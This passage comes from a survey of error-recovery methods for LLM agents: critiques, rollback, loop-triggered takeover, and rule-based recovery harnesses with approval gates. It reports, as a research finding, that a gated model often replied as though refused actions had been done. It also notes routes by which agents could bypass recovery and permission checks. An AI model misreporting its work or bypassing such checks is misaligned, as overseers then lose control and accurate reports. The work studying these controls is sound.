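Xu and colleagues also prompted the original model to reflect at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. For each method, the table shows the issues on Pro that the method resolved but the original run did not, and those that the original run resolved but the method did not. All figures are shares of the whole benchmark.

| Method | Newly resolved | Newly failed | Net gain |
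|---|---|---|---|
| One longer run | 4.4% | 3.5% | 0.9 |
| Two restarts | 6.0% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| Scheduled reflection | 6.6% | 4.8% | 1.8 |
| RIPPLE | 8.8% | 2.3% | 6.5 |

Scheduled reflection repaired more than it damaged, but restarting the task gained slightly more with about the same number of tokens. In this report's terms, scheduled reflection had a repair rate of about 13% and a damage rate of 9%, compared with 18% and 4.5% for RIPPLE. Some of the damage under scheduled reflection has other causes. A longer run with no reflection also lost 3.5% of issues, presumably because an agent that repeats a task does not always succeed twice.

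Scheduled reflection's main weakness was false alarms. Xu and colleagues tested it and RIPPLE on 400 saved moments from the original model's runs when nothing had gone wrong. Scheduled reflection triggered a recovery in 71.5% of them, and RIPPLE in 8.9%. At 800 other moments, when there was a mistake to correct, scheduled reflection diagnosed 55.8% correctly and RIPPLE 81.5%.

### What the critique says and when it comes

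A critique might help just by making the agent pause and use more tokens. To test this, Xu and colleagues restarted the trained model from identical states, with the same repository, remaining budget and random seed, and changed only the critique. They counted a run as a recovery if the agent fixed more tests than it broke over the next eight turns.

| Critique | Recovery | Newly failing tests |
|---|---|---|
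| The model's own, in full | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Direction without evidence | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Evidence without direction | 44.7% | 5.7% |
| In full, five turns late | 46.0% | 8.5% |
| The teacher's | 66.5% | 2.1% |

The generic critique matched the real one in length and style but named no specific cause or remedy. It recovered only 2.2 of the 23.1 points lost by removing the critique, so extra text explains little of the benefit. The direction of the repair was the most useful part of the critique. It recovered 15.6 points on its own, while the evidence alone recovered 4.9.

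The wrong-direction critique was fluent and consistent with what had happened so far, but it recommended a repair that conflicted with the real cause. The model followed it often enough to do worse and break far more working code than it did with no critique. If right critiques do as well as the teacher's and wrong ones do as badly as this one, then by a rough calculation critiques raise the recovery rate when more than about 35% of them are right, but about 72% must be right to avoid breaking more tests than giving no critique would.

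Delay removed most of the benefit. If the eight turns were counted from the original moment, the late critique had only three turns to take effect, which would explain part of the loss. But the late critique also led to more newly failing tests than no critique, perhaps because the agent had already built on its mistake.

These figures may not apply to a model that was not trained to write a critique and act on it. RIPPLE was, so removing the critique takes away a step it relies on. A model without that training might lose less when the critique is removed, and might also gain less from having one.

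### When the code can still be repaired

Even a good critique cannot help if the cause is hidden or too little of the budget remains to undo the damage. A separate model labelled each of the 800 moments for these two conditions. The table shows the share of moments that ended in a resolved task.

| State of the run | Gain in points | Original model | RIPPLE | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause clear, code repairable within the budget | 20.4 | 42.7% | 63.1% | 248 |
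| Cause clear, code beyond repair | 5.8 | 31.6% | 37.4% | 174 |
| Cause unclear, code repairable within the budget | 4.7 | 27.2% | 31.9% | 206 |
| Cause unclear, code beyond repair | 1.7 | 12.8% | 14.5% | 172 |

The gain with both conditions present was 20 points, compared with about nine if their effects had added up. The 248 favourable cases make up 31% of the total but produced about 69% of the additional resolved tasks.

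Evidence other than a failed test also led to gains. In the favourable cases, the gain was 20.8 points with evidence from test output, 21.7 with evidence from a compiler, and 18.5 when the evidence was an inconsistency between files that had not yet caused an error. An entry condition for the recovery state that requires a failure would miss such inconsistencies.

An entry test for a programming agent must therefore check more than whether something failed. It must first rule out a false alarm, such as a temporary network fault or a test that demands the wrong behaviour. If the failure is real but its cause is unclear, the agent should run a narrower test or read a log before editing anything, because a confident repair in the wrong direction did more harm than no critique. If the cause is clear but the code cannot be repaired within the budget, another critique will add little, and the harness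 would do better to restore an earlier version or hand the task to a person.

Timing makes these judgements harder. Waiting may produce more evidence, but the agent keeps editing in the meantime. The teacher still located the start of mistakes reasonably well when it scanned runs step by step, with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.90 for a version that saw the whole run. Judging whether a repair is still possible may be harder. Xu and colleagues report how well human auditors agreed with the labels for mistakes, diagnoses and actions, but they do not report this for the labels for sufficient evidence and repairable code. They also did not test a gate that used those two labels to decide whether an agent should attempt recovery.

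## Rollback and bounded takeover in interactive agents

A critique did little to help RIPPLE's programming agent once it could no longer repair its code within the remaining budget. Agents that act in a simulated house, on a website or in a mailbox face a similar problem, because each action changes what the next one can do. Researchers have tried two remedies, returning the environment to an earlier state and handing control to a stronger model for a few steps.

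*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a failed run from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel, and an agent in this game can hold only one object at a time. It then tried to clean the towel, pick up a bar of soap and, when it found the right cloth, pick that up too, but every attempt returned "Nothing happens."

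Through self-critique, the agent might have worked out that it needed the cloth and not the towel, but its hand would still have been full. It could have put the towel down, but only after identifying its full hand as the problem. Rolling back to before it picked up the towel would have freed the hand whatever the agent believed.

### Rollback-Induced Reflection

In Rollback-Induced Reflection, a system by Yu, Yao and colleagues, the harness saves a checkpoint of the environment and the agent's history before each action. A rollback restores both, while a separate memory keeps what the agent learned on the abandoned path.

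The acting agent can only request a rollback. It gives a reason but cannot choose where to return to. A reviewer, which is the same model with a different prompt, then grants or refuses the request. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent does not notice that it is stuck. The first inspection comes after six steps, and each later interval is

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

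where ρ is the urgency, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer gave at its last inspection. With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.8 means another inspection after about five steps.

The reviewer is instructed to let the agent continue by default. If an action fails repeatedly, the reviewer must first consider whether the agent has missed a precondition, such as being in the right room. The reviewer should approve a rollback when the agent gets stuck in a loop or stops learning anything new. A false belief alone doesn't justify a rollback, because the memory is kept and may still contain the belief.

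The same model chooses the restore point in two stages. It first picks a narrow stretch of the run that probably contains the decisive mistake, then compares summaries of the checkpoints in that stretch. It should choose the latest checkpoint where the diagnosed obstacle is absent, so the agent loses as little good work as possible.

The memory holds the task, facts about how the environment behaves, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. It omits the agent's current position and possessions, since the rollback has changed them. A new analysis replaces the old one after each rollback, while the facts and milestones accumulate.

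### Separating rollback from reflection

The benchmarks were ALFWorld, the science experiments of the text game ScienceWorld, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. Compared with an agent that had no recovery method, average success rose from 39.2% to 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, from 62.9% to 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 71.9% to 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. An earlier system, GA-Rollback, lowered DeepSeek-V3's average from 62.9% to 47.7%, so rollback alone is not enough to improve an agent.

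Yu, Yao and colleagues then tested the method on 271 ScienceWorld tasks with each half removed in turn. The "rollback only" version kept the reviewer and the restored checkpoints but withheld the memory from the acting agent.

| Model | No recovery | Reflection only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
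| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

Each half helped every model, and both together helped more. Only DeepSeek's results show the halves reinforcing each other. Together they added 8.9 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. For Qwen3.8-27B, the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, and for Qwen3-14B it is smaller than the sum. These differences may be less certain than they look. The paper describes its results as averages of three runs, but every score in the table for the two stronger models corresponds to a whole number of tasks, as one would expect from a single run.

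The choice of restore point made a large difference to Qwen3.8-27B. It scored 71.6% when every rollback returned to the start of the task and 72.0% when the model picked a checkpoint in one stage, both below the 75.6% it reached with no rollback. With DeepSeek, the full method averaged less than one rollback per task but needed almost ten extra model calls, mostly for reviews.

Rollback can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. In one ScienceWorld run, the agent was in the bedroom and tried to pick up a battery that was in the workshop. The game returned a message that it did not recognise the action, so the agent blamed the wording, and its memory contained the same diagnosis. A rollback granted for a different reason happened to return the agent to the workshop, where the same command worked.

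### When the false diagnosis survives

In the run with the towel, a wrong diagnosis misdirected the first two rollbacks. The reviewer followed its instructions to suspect an unmet precondition, but looked for it in the sink and the objects instead of the agent's hand. Both rollbacks therefore returned to a checkpoint where the agent was still holding the towel. The selector's justification for the second was partly that this kept the towel available for other cleaning attempts.

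The fourth rollback finally returned to the start, when the agent's hand was empty. By then, though, the memory was accumulating entries about the agent being unable to interact with the cloth. The agent immediately picked up the towel again. Six of the nine rollbacks returned to the same checkpoint, partly because the selector misinterpreted a count of earlier returns and favoured the higher number. The run ended after 100 steps.

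In another failed run, the agent had to make red paper. It found a recipe for mixing paper and red paint, and it later obtained the paint. But its first attempt to pick up the paper had failed, and the advice in memory was still to find the correct name or method. Over 150 steps and 14 rollbacks, the agent made 39 attempts to look at the paper or pick it up, using two versions of the paper's name, and never used the command "mix". The restore points were mostly reasonable, but the agent never proposed a different action when it reflected.

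Both runs come from a diagnostic set with longer step limits, chosen because recovery failed repeatedly, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. They do show that written safeguards are not enough. The memory prompt forbids a bare verdict that something "does not work", because the next attempt will take it literally, but recovery still failed in both runs.

### Recovery that the model requests and recovery that the controller forces

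Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, trained Qwen3-4B to return to earlier checkpoints and write useful reflections. In their system, ReTRAIL, the model can request a recovery, and no reviewer can refuse a valid request. The controller can also force a recovery when it detects a failure, such as an uncovered mine in Minesweeper, but the model still selects the checkpoint. In both cases, the model writes its reflection before the environment returns to that checkpoint.

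The table compares the trained model without rewinding, with rewinds it requests itself, and with up to three attempts in which the controller also forces recovery after a failure. Each run is limited to 60 model calls, including those for reflection.

| Benchmark | No rewind | Requested rewinds | Requested and forced, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
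| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

Requested rewinds added 5.6 points on average, and forced recovery with further attempts added another 12.9. The last column also includes extra attempts and a reliable signal of failure, so the comparison does not show that a controller judges better than the model. In Minesweeper, failure also reveals part of the solution. The boards had only three mines, so a player who uncovers one, notes its position and goes back has a much easier puzzle, which is possible only in a simulator.

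Requested rewinds help most in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can never come out. A model that predicts the mistake can abandon the branch before the puzzle becomes unsolvable.

Training appears to matter more than access to the rewind command. When Ye and colleagues gave the same command to nine other methods, average success fell for six of them and rose by at most 2.3 points for the other three. The written lesson mattered mainly after forced recoveries. Replacing it with the raw record of the abandoned branch lowered the model's Minesweeper score from 63.5% to 61.8% with requested rewinds and from 95.3% to 69.7% with three attempts.

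### Loop-triggered routing

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes LoopRoute, which interrupts an agent's loops without restoring an earlier state. The default agent is Jev, a fast and inexpensive model that scores the permitted actions and writes no reasoning. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed state, the router discards the proposal and lets a large language model choose the next two actions. Control then returns to Jev without a test of whether the recovery succeeded, and another loop can trigger another takeover.

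In one ALFWorld task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it and then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the microwave for the third time, the language model took over, opened the door and removed the tomato. Jev finished the task six steps later. In a run without the language model, it had used all 100 steps.

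The table gives average success across seven language models. MapReader is a navigation game, and in the cooking game the agent prepares a meal from a recipe. "Repeats blocked" means Jev had to take its next-best action instead of repeating itself, without help from a language model. The savings are for LoopRoute, relative to using the language model for every action.

| Benchmark | Jev alone | Repeats blocked | LoopRoute | Language model throughout | Time saved | Cost saved |
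|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 67% | 71% |
| MapReader | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 31% | 31% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% | 53% | 46% |

With GPT-6 Astra, for example, an ALFWorld task cost 46 cents when the language model chose every action, 5.3 cents with LoopRoute and 0.7 cents with Jev alone. Astra solved every task in the first two setups.

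Blocking repeats on MapReader almost eliminated them but left 38 of 100 tasks unsolved, so breaking the loop was only part of the benefit. Timing also seems to matter. When the language model took over at random moments, for about the same total number of actions, success was 74% on MapReader and 75% on cooking, compared with 99% and 86% for LoopRoute. But the random version returned control after one action, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of taking two actions in a row.

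The same rule worked with five other fast models, but it did not always save computation. Laya solved none of the MapReader tasks alone and 88% with LoopRoute. However, the router made 1,763 requests to the language model, slightly more than the 1,740 required when using that model throughout.

The failures reflect the lack of an exit test. With DeepSeek, seven ALFWorld runs reached the step limit after 8 to 13 takeovers each. It is unclear from the records whether the language model failed to make progress or Jev undid that progress afterwards. Longer takeovers did not clearly help. On 60 additional tasks, the agent solved 52 with one-action takeovers, 53 with two-action takeovers and 50 with three-action takeovers.

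### How close these systems come to a recovery state

| Part | Rollback-Induced Reflection | ReTRAIL | LoopRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Reviewer's approval | Model's request or a detected failure | Third proposal of the same action in the same state |
| Repair actions | Restore a checkpoint, update the memory | Write a reflection, restore a checkpoint | Language model chooses two actions |
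| Budget | 20 rollbacks | 60 calls, three requested rewinds, three attempts | Two actions per takeover, no limit on takeovers |
| Exit test | None | None | None |
| Fallback | None | None | None |

None of these systems has a complete recovery state under the five-part definition. Rollback-Induced Reflection comes closest, because it separates the request from the decision and looks for a checkpoint without the diagnosed obstacle. But the model that made the diagnosis also judges whether the obstacle is gone, which is how the agent returned to the sink with a full hand. LoopRoute has the clearest entry test and a strict limit on each intervention, so "bounded takeover" describes it better than "recovery state". When recovery keeps failing, all three systems run out of steps or attempts instead of calling a person.

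### Stagnation compared with confidence

Repetition was a very good sign that Jev was failing. According to the published counts for the three benchmarks, 135 of its 137 failed runs contained a loop, as did 24 of its 197 successful ones. Using loops to detect failure would therefore have a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, better than any of the confidence gates described earlier achieved on its own tasks. Part of this link is to be expected, because an agent that takes 100 steps in a small world without finishing will almost certainly repeat itself. The counts also do not show how early the loops began.

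The only direct comparison also favours repetition as the trigger. On ALFWorld, Yu, Ma and colleagues added a second trigger to LoopRoute that fired when Jev's reported confidence fell below 0.15. Requests to the language model rose from 230 to 399, but the number of tasks solved stayed at 127 of 134. They did not test confidence as the only trigger, nor did they test a calibrated version of it.

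A harness can detect stagnation without calling a model. The coding harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks its log for commands repeated with the same error and for repeated reading without an edit. The designer still has to define what counts as the same state, and Yu, Ma and colleagues did so separately for each game. Small variations can also delay an exact match. The 39 attempts on the paper used four different commands, which a router like LoopRoute's would count separately.

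Other systems measure progress more loosely. The agent in Kadu and Krishnan's *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* starts a causal diagnosis after five consecutive low progress scores. With Qwen-3-8B, success on ALFWorld rose from 35.1% to 75.4%. But a tree search using the same amount of compute came within 2.7 points of that result, so the trigger may have contributed little.

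Even a critic with a good trigger needs a limit on how often it runs. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) added a critic that runs only when an agent stagnates, along with a filter that blocks invalid actions. The agent's ScienceWorld score rose from 51.7 to 64.3. The filter probably accounted for most of the gain, since it blocked about 20 actions per task while the critic ran 1.35 times. When the researchers raised the critic's limit from three calls to six, the score fell to 53.0.

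Stagnation and doubt also call for different responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a stuck agent try a new approach, and that an agent that is making progress but may be on the wrong track pause to check its assumptions. Repetition is therefore the better trigger for a stuck agent whose actions are reversible, but it gives no warning of a single disastrous action.

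### Actions that no rollback can undo

In the cooking game, waiting for a loop can mean intervening too late. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action but only 83 under LoopRoute, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient. Breaking loops can also expose more of these errors. Jev alone lost three games to irreversible actions and ran out of steps in 43. With repeats blocked, it ran out of steps in 21 but lost 13 to them, presumably because it got further into the recipe.

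Outside a game, even a checkpoint captures only part of an agent's environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint and restores the files in its workspace, but it cannot reverse network requests or calls to outside services. Yu, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rollback cannot unsend an email either.

After a rollback, an agent may also resend an email, because the restored history comes from before the agent sent it. The memory in Rollback-Induced Reflection treats past achievements as no longer current, which is correct for a towel but wrong for an email, which stays sent. To restore an earlier state in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, both rollback systems can restart the game and replay the earlier actions, but replaying a real agent's actions could repeat a payment or a message. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the earlier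 results from its log.

Some actions cannot be reversed but can be compensated for. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipient has still read the notification. The paper's rollback preview marks the effects that it cannot compensate for automatically. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation before any action that the system cannot compensate for.

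*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) expands this distinction into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for the least recoverable. Delivering content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message. An action counts as exactly reversible only if it leaves a full record of the previous state, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change. Even then, restoring a file can erase a colleague's later edits.

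Their harness lets existing permissions decide for the two most reversible classes and requires approval for the other three. Replayed on 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that asked before every change would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions. Saving a copy of a file before changing it, so that the agent could proceed without asking, removed only one request.

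## Proposals for rule-governed recovery

Waghmare and Sufi's harness doesn't let the model decide whether to go ahead with an action that it may be unable to reverse. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 apply the same restriction to recovery as a whole. The model may still diagnose a failure and write the repair, but ordinary code determines which repairs it can try, how many times, and what happens if they fail.

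### The case for outside rules

In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads the record of the task so far and picks the next action. After a failure, it can retry, skip the step or change its plan any number of times. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* classified 70 open-source agent projects and found that about 60% worked this way. The paper objects that such an agent can repeat a failing approach indefinitely, and that once the agent changes its plan, nobody can tell which plan led to which action. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, adds that a model that controls its own workflow can be as wrong about what to do next as about the work itself.

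Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that recovery rules inside a robot agent's prompt or control loop are hard to audit, and hard to change when the robot moves from a simulator to a room with people in it. They put policy checks, monitoring, rollback and human override in a separate layer, which an operator can reconfigure without changing the agent. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When execution drifted off course, robots continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the layer and 100% without it. Simpler filters, which checked each action only before it began, blocked unauthorised actions just as well but detected none of the violations that arose later. These figures measure compliance with a policy, not whether the robots got better at their tasks.

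*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for a team of negotiating agents. Ordinary code detects a deadlock and runs the recovery, while a language model writes the strategy and the drafts.

### A fixed order of repairs

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* proposes a design called Graph Harness. A planner divides the task into steps and records which steps depend on which, and that version of the plan can't change while it runs. A separate recovery layer handles failures and keeps their history out of the steps, so a retried step starts without any account of what went wrong. In Reflexion, by contrast, the next attempt begins with a lesson from the last one.

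The recovery layer has three remedies. A retry runs the step again unchanged, which suits a network timeout. A patch changes the step's settings, for example after the step's output fails a check. A replan replaces the whole plan with a new version. The code labels each step "pristine", "retried" or "patched", and checks that label before allowing a remedy.

Suppose an agent has to fix a login bug and the planner has two candidate fixes, A and B. Only one needs to succeed, but the planner mistakenly writes a plan that requires both, and A can't work. The paper describes this planning error, and its rules imply the following sequence.

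| Request to the recovery layer | Record for fix A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replan | pristine | Refused |
| Patch | pristine | Refused |
| Retry | pristine | A runs and fails, and the record becomes "retried" |
| Replan | retried | Refused |
| Patch | retried | A runs and fails, and the record becomes "patched" |
| Replan | patched | Accepted, and version 2 of the plan needs only one fix |

The order holds because the recovery layer can act only through three functions, each of which checks the record first. A persuasive diagnosis from the model doesn't affect the check, but code that edited the record directly would bypass it.

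This rule stops an agent from discarding a sound plan over a brief network fault. In the login example, though, replanning was the right remedy from the start, and the agent wasted two attempts before the rule allowed it. A wasted attempt that writes to a database may also do damage, so the design allows fewer retries for such steps and can require a person's approval.

The specification also seems to contradict itself. Its transition table moves a step with a structural error, such as a missing dependency, straight to "failed", a state that no step can leave. The step can then be neither retried nor patched, so its record stays "pristine" and the code does not allow replanning, which is the paper's own remedy for structural errors. An implementation would need an exception. This is a position paper with no implementation or experiments, and trying to implement the specification would probably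 have exposed the problem.

*Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) instead matches the remedy to the error. When a tool call fails, its code looks for a recovery rule that fits the error and retries the step according to that rule. This avoids pointless retries, but only if the system identifies the error correctly. The main advantage of a fixed order is that it doesn't need a correct diagnosis. A reasonable compromise would let the code skip a level only on evidence from outside the model, such as a file-not-found error.

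### Checks after each generation

Thompson's Dual-State Architecture keeps a record of which checks the work has passed, separate from everything the model writes. A guard, which is a program such as a syntax checker or a set of unit tests, checks each output. If the output passes, the workflow moves on. If it fails, the workflow stays where it is, the guard's error message is added to the prompt, and the model tries again, up to a limit. A March 2026 revision adds a three-level recovery hierarchy. The tests described here come from the original version, which only retries.

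Thompson tested 13 small models (1.3 to 15 billion parameters) on three programming tasks: a cache, a template engine and a password validator. Each model ran 50 single-attempt trials of each task, and 50 more with a guard and up to three retries. The best-known result is a 66-point gain. Every trial repeated the same task, so at least one of four fresh attempts without error messages should succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, where p is the single-attempt success rate. The last column gives this probability.

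| Model and task | One attempt | With guard and retries | Four fresh attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B, password | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, cache | 48% | 98% | 93% |
| Yi-Coder 9B, template | 56% | 98% | 96% |
| Granite-Code 8B, template | 50% | 76% | 94% |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B, password | 24% | 36% | 67% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B, cache | 60% | 58% | 97% |

StarCoder2 clearly benefited from the error messages. Much smaller models solved the password task at the first attempt, so StarCoder2 was probably making one consistent mistake that the guard exposed. In most other cases the gain was within a few points of what fresh attempts would have given, and in the last three rows it was far lower. Seeing a failed program and its error message may have kept those models from trying a different approach. The guard was still useful, because without tests nobody would know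 which of the four attempts to keep.

Thompson also derives how many attempts a workflow needs. If each attempt passes its guard with probability at least ε, the chance that R attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ᴿ. For a workflow of K steps to finish with probability δ, the limit must be at least

R = ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)

With ten steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, each step needs up to eight attempts. The guarantee covers only passing the guards, so a step that passes can still be wrong. It fails if the model misinterprets a step so badly that ε is close to zero.

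A second experiment shows that the guard itself can be unreliable. Three Qwen models first wrote tests and then had to write a program that passed them. Across six tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 70% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter model 36%. On a password task, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models never succeeded, although both had scored 100% on a password task when Thompson supplied the tests. Many of the generated tests expected the wrong result, such as error messages in the wrong order. Thompson recommends that a person check the tests before the model writes the program.

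### Signals during generation

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Epistemic Control Loop, which would intervene earlier, while the model is still writing. It would use the model's internal activity and the agreement among sampled answers to estimate whether the model is recalling something or guessing. If signs of instability rose, the loop would reduce the randomness of the output, run a check, return to an earlier step or allow more computation. It would also store statements the model made in a stable state and flag later reversals.

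A guard can definitively pass or fail a finished output, but only if a program can test the work. The control loop could in principle also cover legal or medical advice, for which no such test exists, but its signal would be much weaker evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the signals "hypothesised regulatory affordances" and accept that a small change of wording might shift the model's internal activity when nothing is wrong. Yan and colleagues did predict wrong answers from internal activity, but their accuracy varied widely between models. In April 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues reported no tests of the loop and had not yet released the technical paper that would explain how it works.

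The stored statements could also preserve mistakes. If a model confidently misread a question, the loop would record the misreading as stable and might then flag the correct reading as an unjustified reversal.

### Advising the model or binding it

A harness can show the model what the rules imply, or it can block any action that breaks them. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the difference in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They did not study recovery itself, but an agent that should take each permitted step once, and no forbidden step, faces a similar problem.

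The agent worked through a procurement project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them redone. A single mistake failed the episode. In the weakest condition, the agent had only the conversation. In the others, it also received an accurate checklist, a direct instruction each turn (for example, that the step was already done), or that instruction plus a gate that refused forbidden actions. The table shows success on ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per cell.

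| Model | Conversation only | Checklist | Instruction | Instruction and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

Accurate information was often not enough. In one episode, the larger model wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. The model scored 70% when it kept its own unverified list and 55% when it read the accurate one.

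The gate helped less with a model that reasoned before each turn, which scored 95% with instructions and 93% with the gate on denser 15-step projects. For the larger model, the gate's lead over instructions also depends on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted an order code as an action even when the agent quoted it while declining, and without that rule the lead is no longer statistically significant.

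A gate with wrong information can do a lot of harm. When the researchers corrupted its record of the project, an average of 0.8 false entries per episode cut success from 98% to 72%, and 1.9 cut it to 41%. Ordinary variation in language also lowered success. After another model reworded the user's requests, the component that matched requests to steps made a mistake on about 2.3% of turns, or roughly once per episode. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone, since an obedient model also follows wrong instructions.

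Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but showing the state without the gate raised it to 52%. PM-Bench tests whether an agent recognises when something it intended to do has become due. A gate that enforced a model's judgement on this lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

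Binding rules therefore suit facts that code can establish without a model, such as whether a step has already had its retry. Graph Harness is justified in enforcing its record of those retries. But deciding whether a retry could help at all usually takes judgement, and if a harness enforces a model's judgement on that question, the model's errors become binding too.

### A recovery controller without a language model

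*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) names no text-generating model in its experiments, although they appear to test a recovery controller directly. The "agent" is a list of numbers that represents its current topic. At each of 30 steps, a program compares this list with a numerical representation of a passage retrieved from HotpotQA, then updates the list. From the fifth step on, the search tool returns passages for a different question.

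The controller averages the squared mismatch over three steps and triggers recovery when the average is higher than in 95% of normal cases. It can switch to a fallback tool, limit how far new passages move the list, or return towards an earlier state. It detected a problem in 79% of 120 episodes but recovered in only about three of those (3%). Recovery means that the mismatch fell back below a set level, not that the agent answered a question correctly.

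Removing the fallback tool reduced the recovery rate to zero. Removing rollback raised it to 11%, and removing the limit on new passages raised it to 19%. The second increase may not be an improvement, since an agent that quickly accepts the wrong passages also has a small mismatch. As Or argues, detecting a problem and recovering from it are separate abilities, but the recovery rates do not carry over to language models.

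### Auditability, cost and fallback

Much of the case for outside rules rests on benefits other than accuracy, and auditability is the easiest of these to obtain. *DART* (2026) builds a recovery layer for agents that run on an explicit state machine, which records the old state, the action, the new state and the change in memory at every step. Thompson's system keeps every rejected output and the reason it was rejected, and Graph Harness links each action to a version of the plan.

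Such a log records which rule fired, but not whether the diagnosis behind it was right. The agent's reply to the user may also differ from the log. In 70 of the 86 cases where Zhang and colleagues' gate refused an action by Qwen3.6-35B, the reply read as though the work had been done. An immediate notice of the refusal solved this problem.

The claim that running time is bounded is stronger, because a time limit works even if every diagnosis is wrong. In Graph Harness, a step with a one-minute timeout and two retries can run for at most three minutes, so ten such steps take at most half an hour, plus any time spent waiting for approval. The proof covers only one version of the plan, so a designer would still have to limit the number of replans.

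Finishing on time doesn't make the result correct. If 95% of the outputs that pass each step's check are right, and errors are independent, all ten steps are right only about 60% of the time. The rules also require more code. The paper estimates 3,300 to 6,500 lines for a minimal version of Graph Harness, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop, and predicts that the overhead will outweigh the benefit on tasks of one to three steps.

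A safe fallback is the hardest of these promises to keep. If nobody answers a request for approval, Graph Harness cancels the step, which is safe as long as no action has taken effect yet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that once an action has affected an outside service, an attempt to compensate for it can also fail, and that none of the recovery systems it lists removes the need to sort out the effects. One of these systems, Cordon, holds outgoing effects in a queue until they pass its checks.

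Recovery can also break security rules that the original plan respected. After a recovery plan is approved but before it runs, someone may revoke a permission it relies on. The system in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives each approved plan a single-use identifier and rejects the plan if the relevant state or permissions have changed since approval. It then checks each operation again immediately before carrying it out. These checks cover only operations that pass through the system, so an agent with another route to the same files or services could bypass them.

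## ReFlect, a controller with an explicit recovery state

ReFlect, by Huang, is one of the few rule-based recovery designs tested for whether recovery makes a language model's answers more accurate. Its controller has a mode named RECOVER, with written rules for entry and exit. Huang ran it on 300 problems with each of two models, and on average it scored the same as asking the models directly. This seems to be mainly because the controller rarely had enough information to start a recovery.

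### Self-critique every three steps

Huang began with a pilot of 360 runs. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each attempted ten problems from each of six benchmarks: competition math (AIME), logic puzzles (ProofWriter), household plans (ALFRED), questions about financial tables (FinQA), questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). They tried each problem with three methods. The first was to answer directly, step by step, and the second was ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions and their results. The third added self-critique to ReAct. Every three steps, the model went through a checklist covering its progress, consistency, assumptions, direction and next decision.

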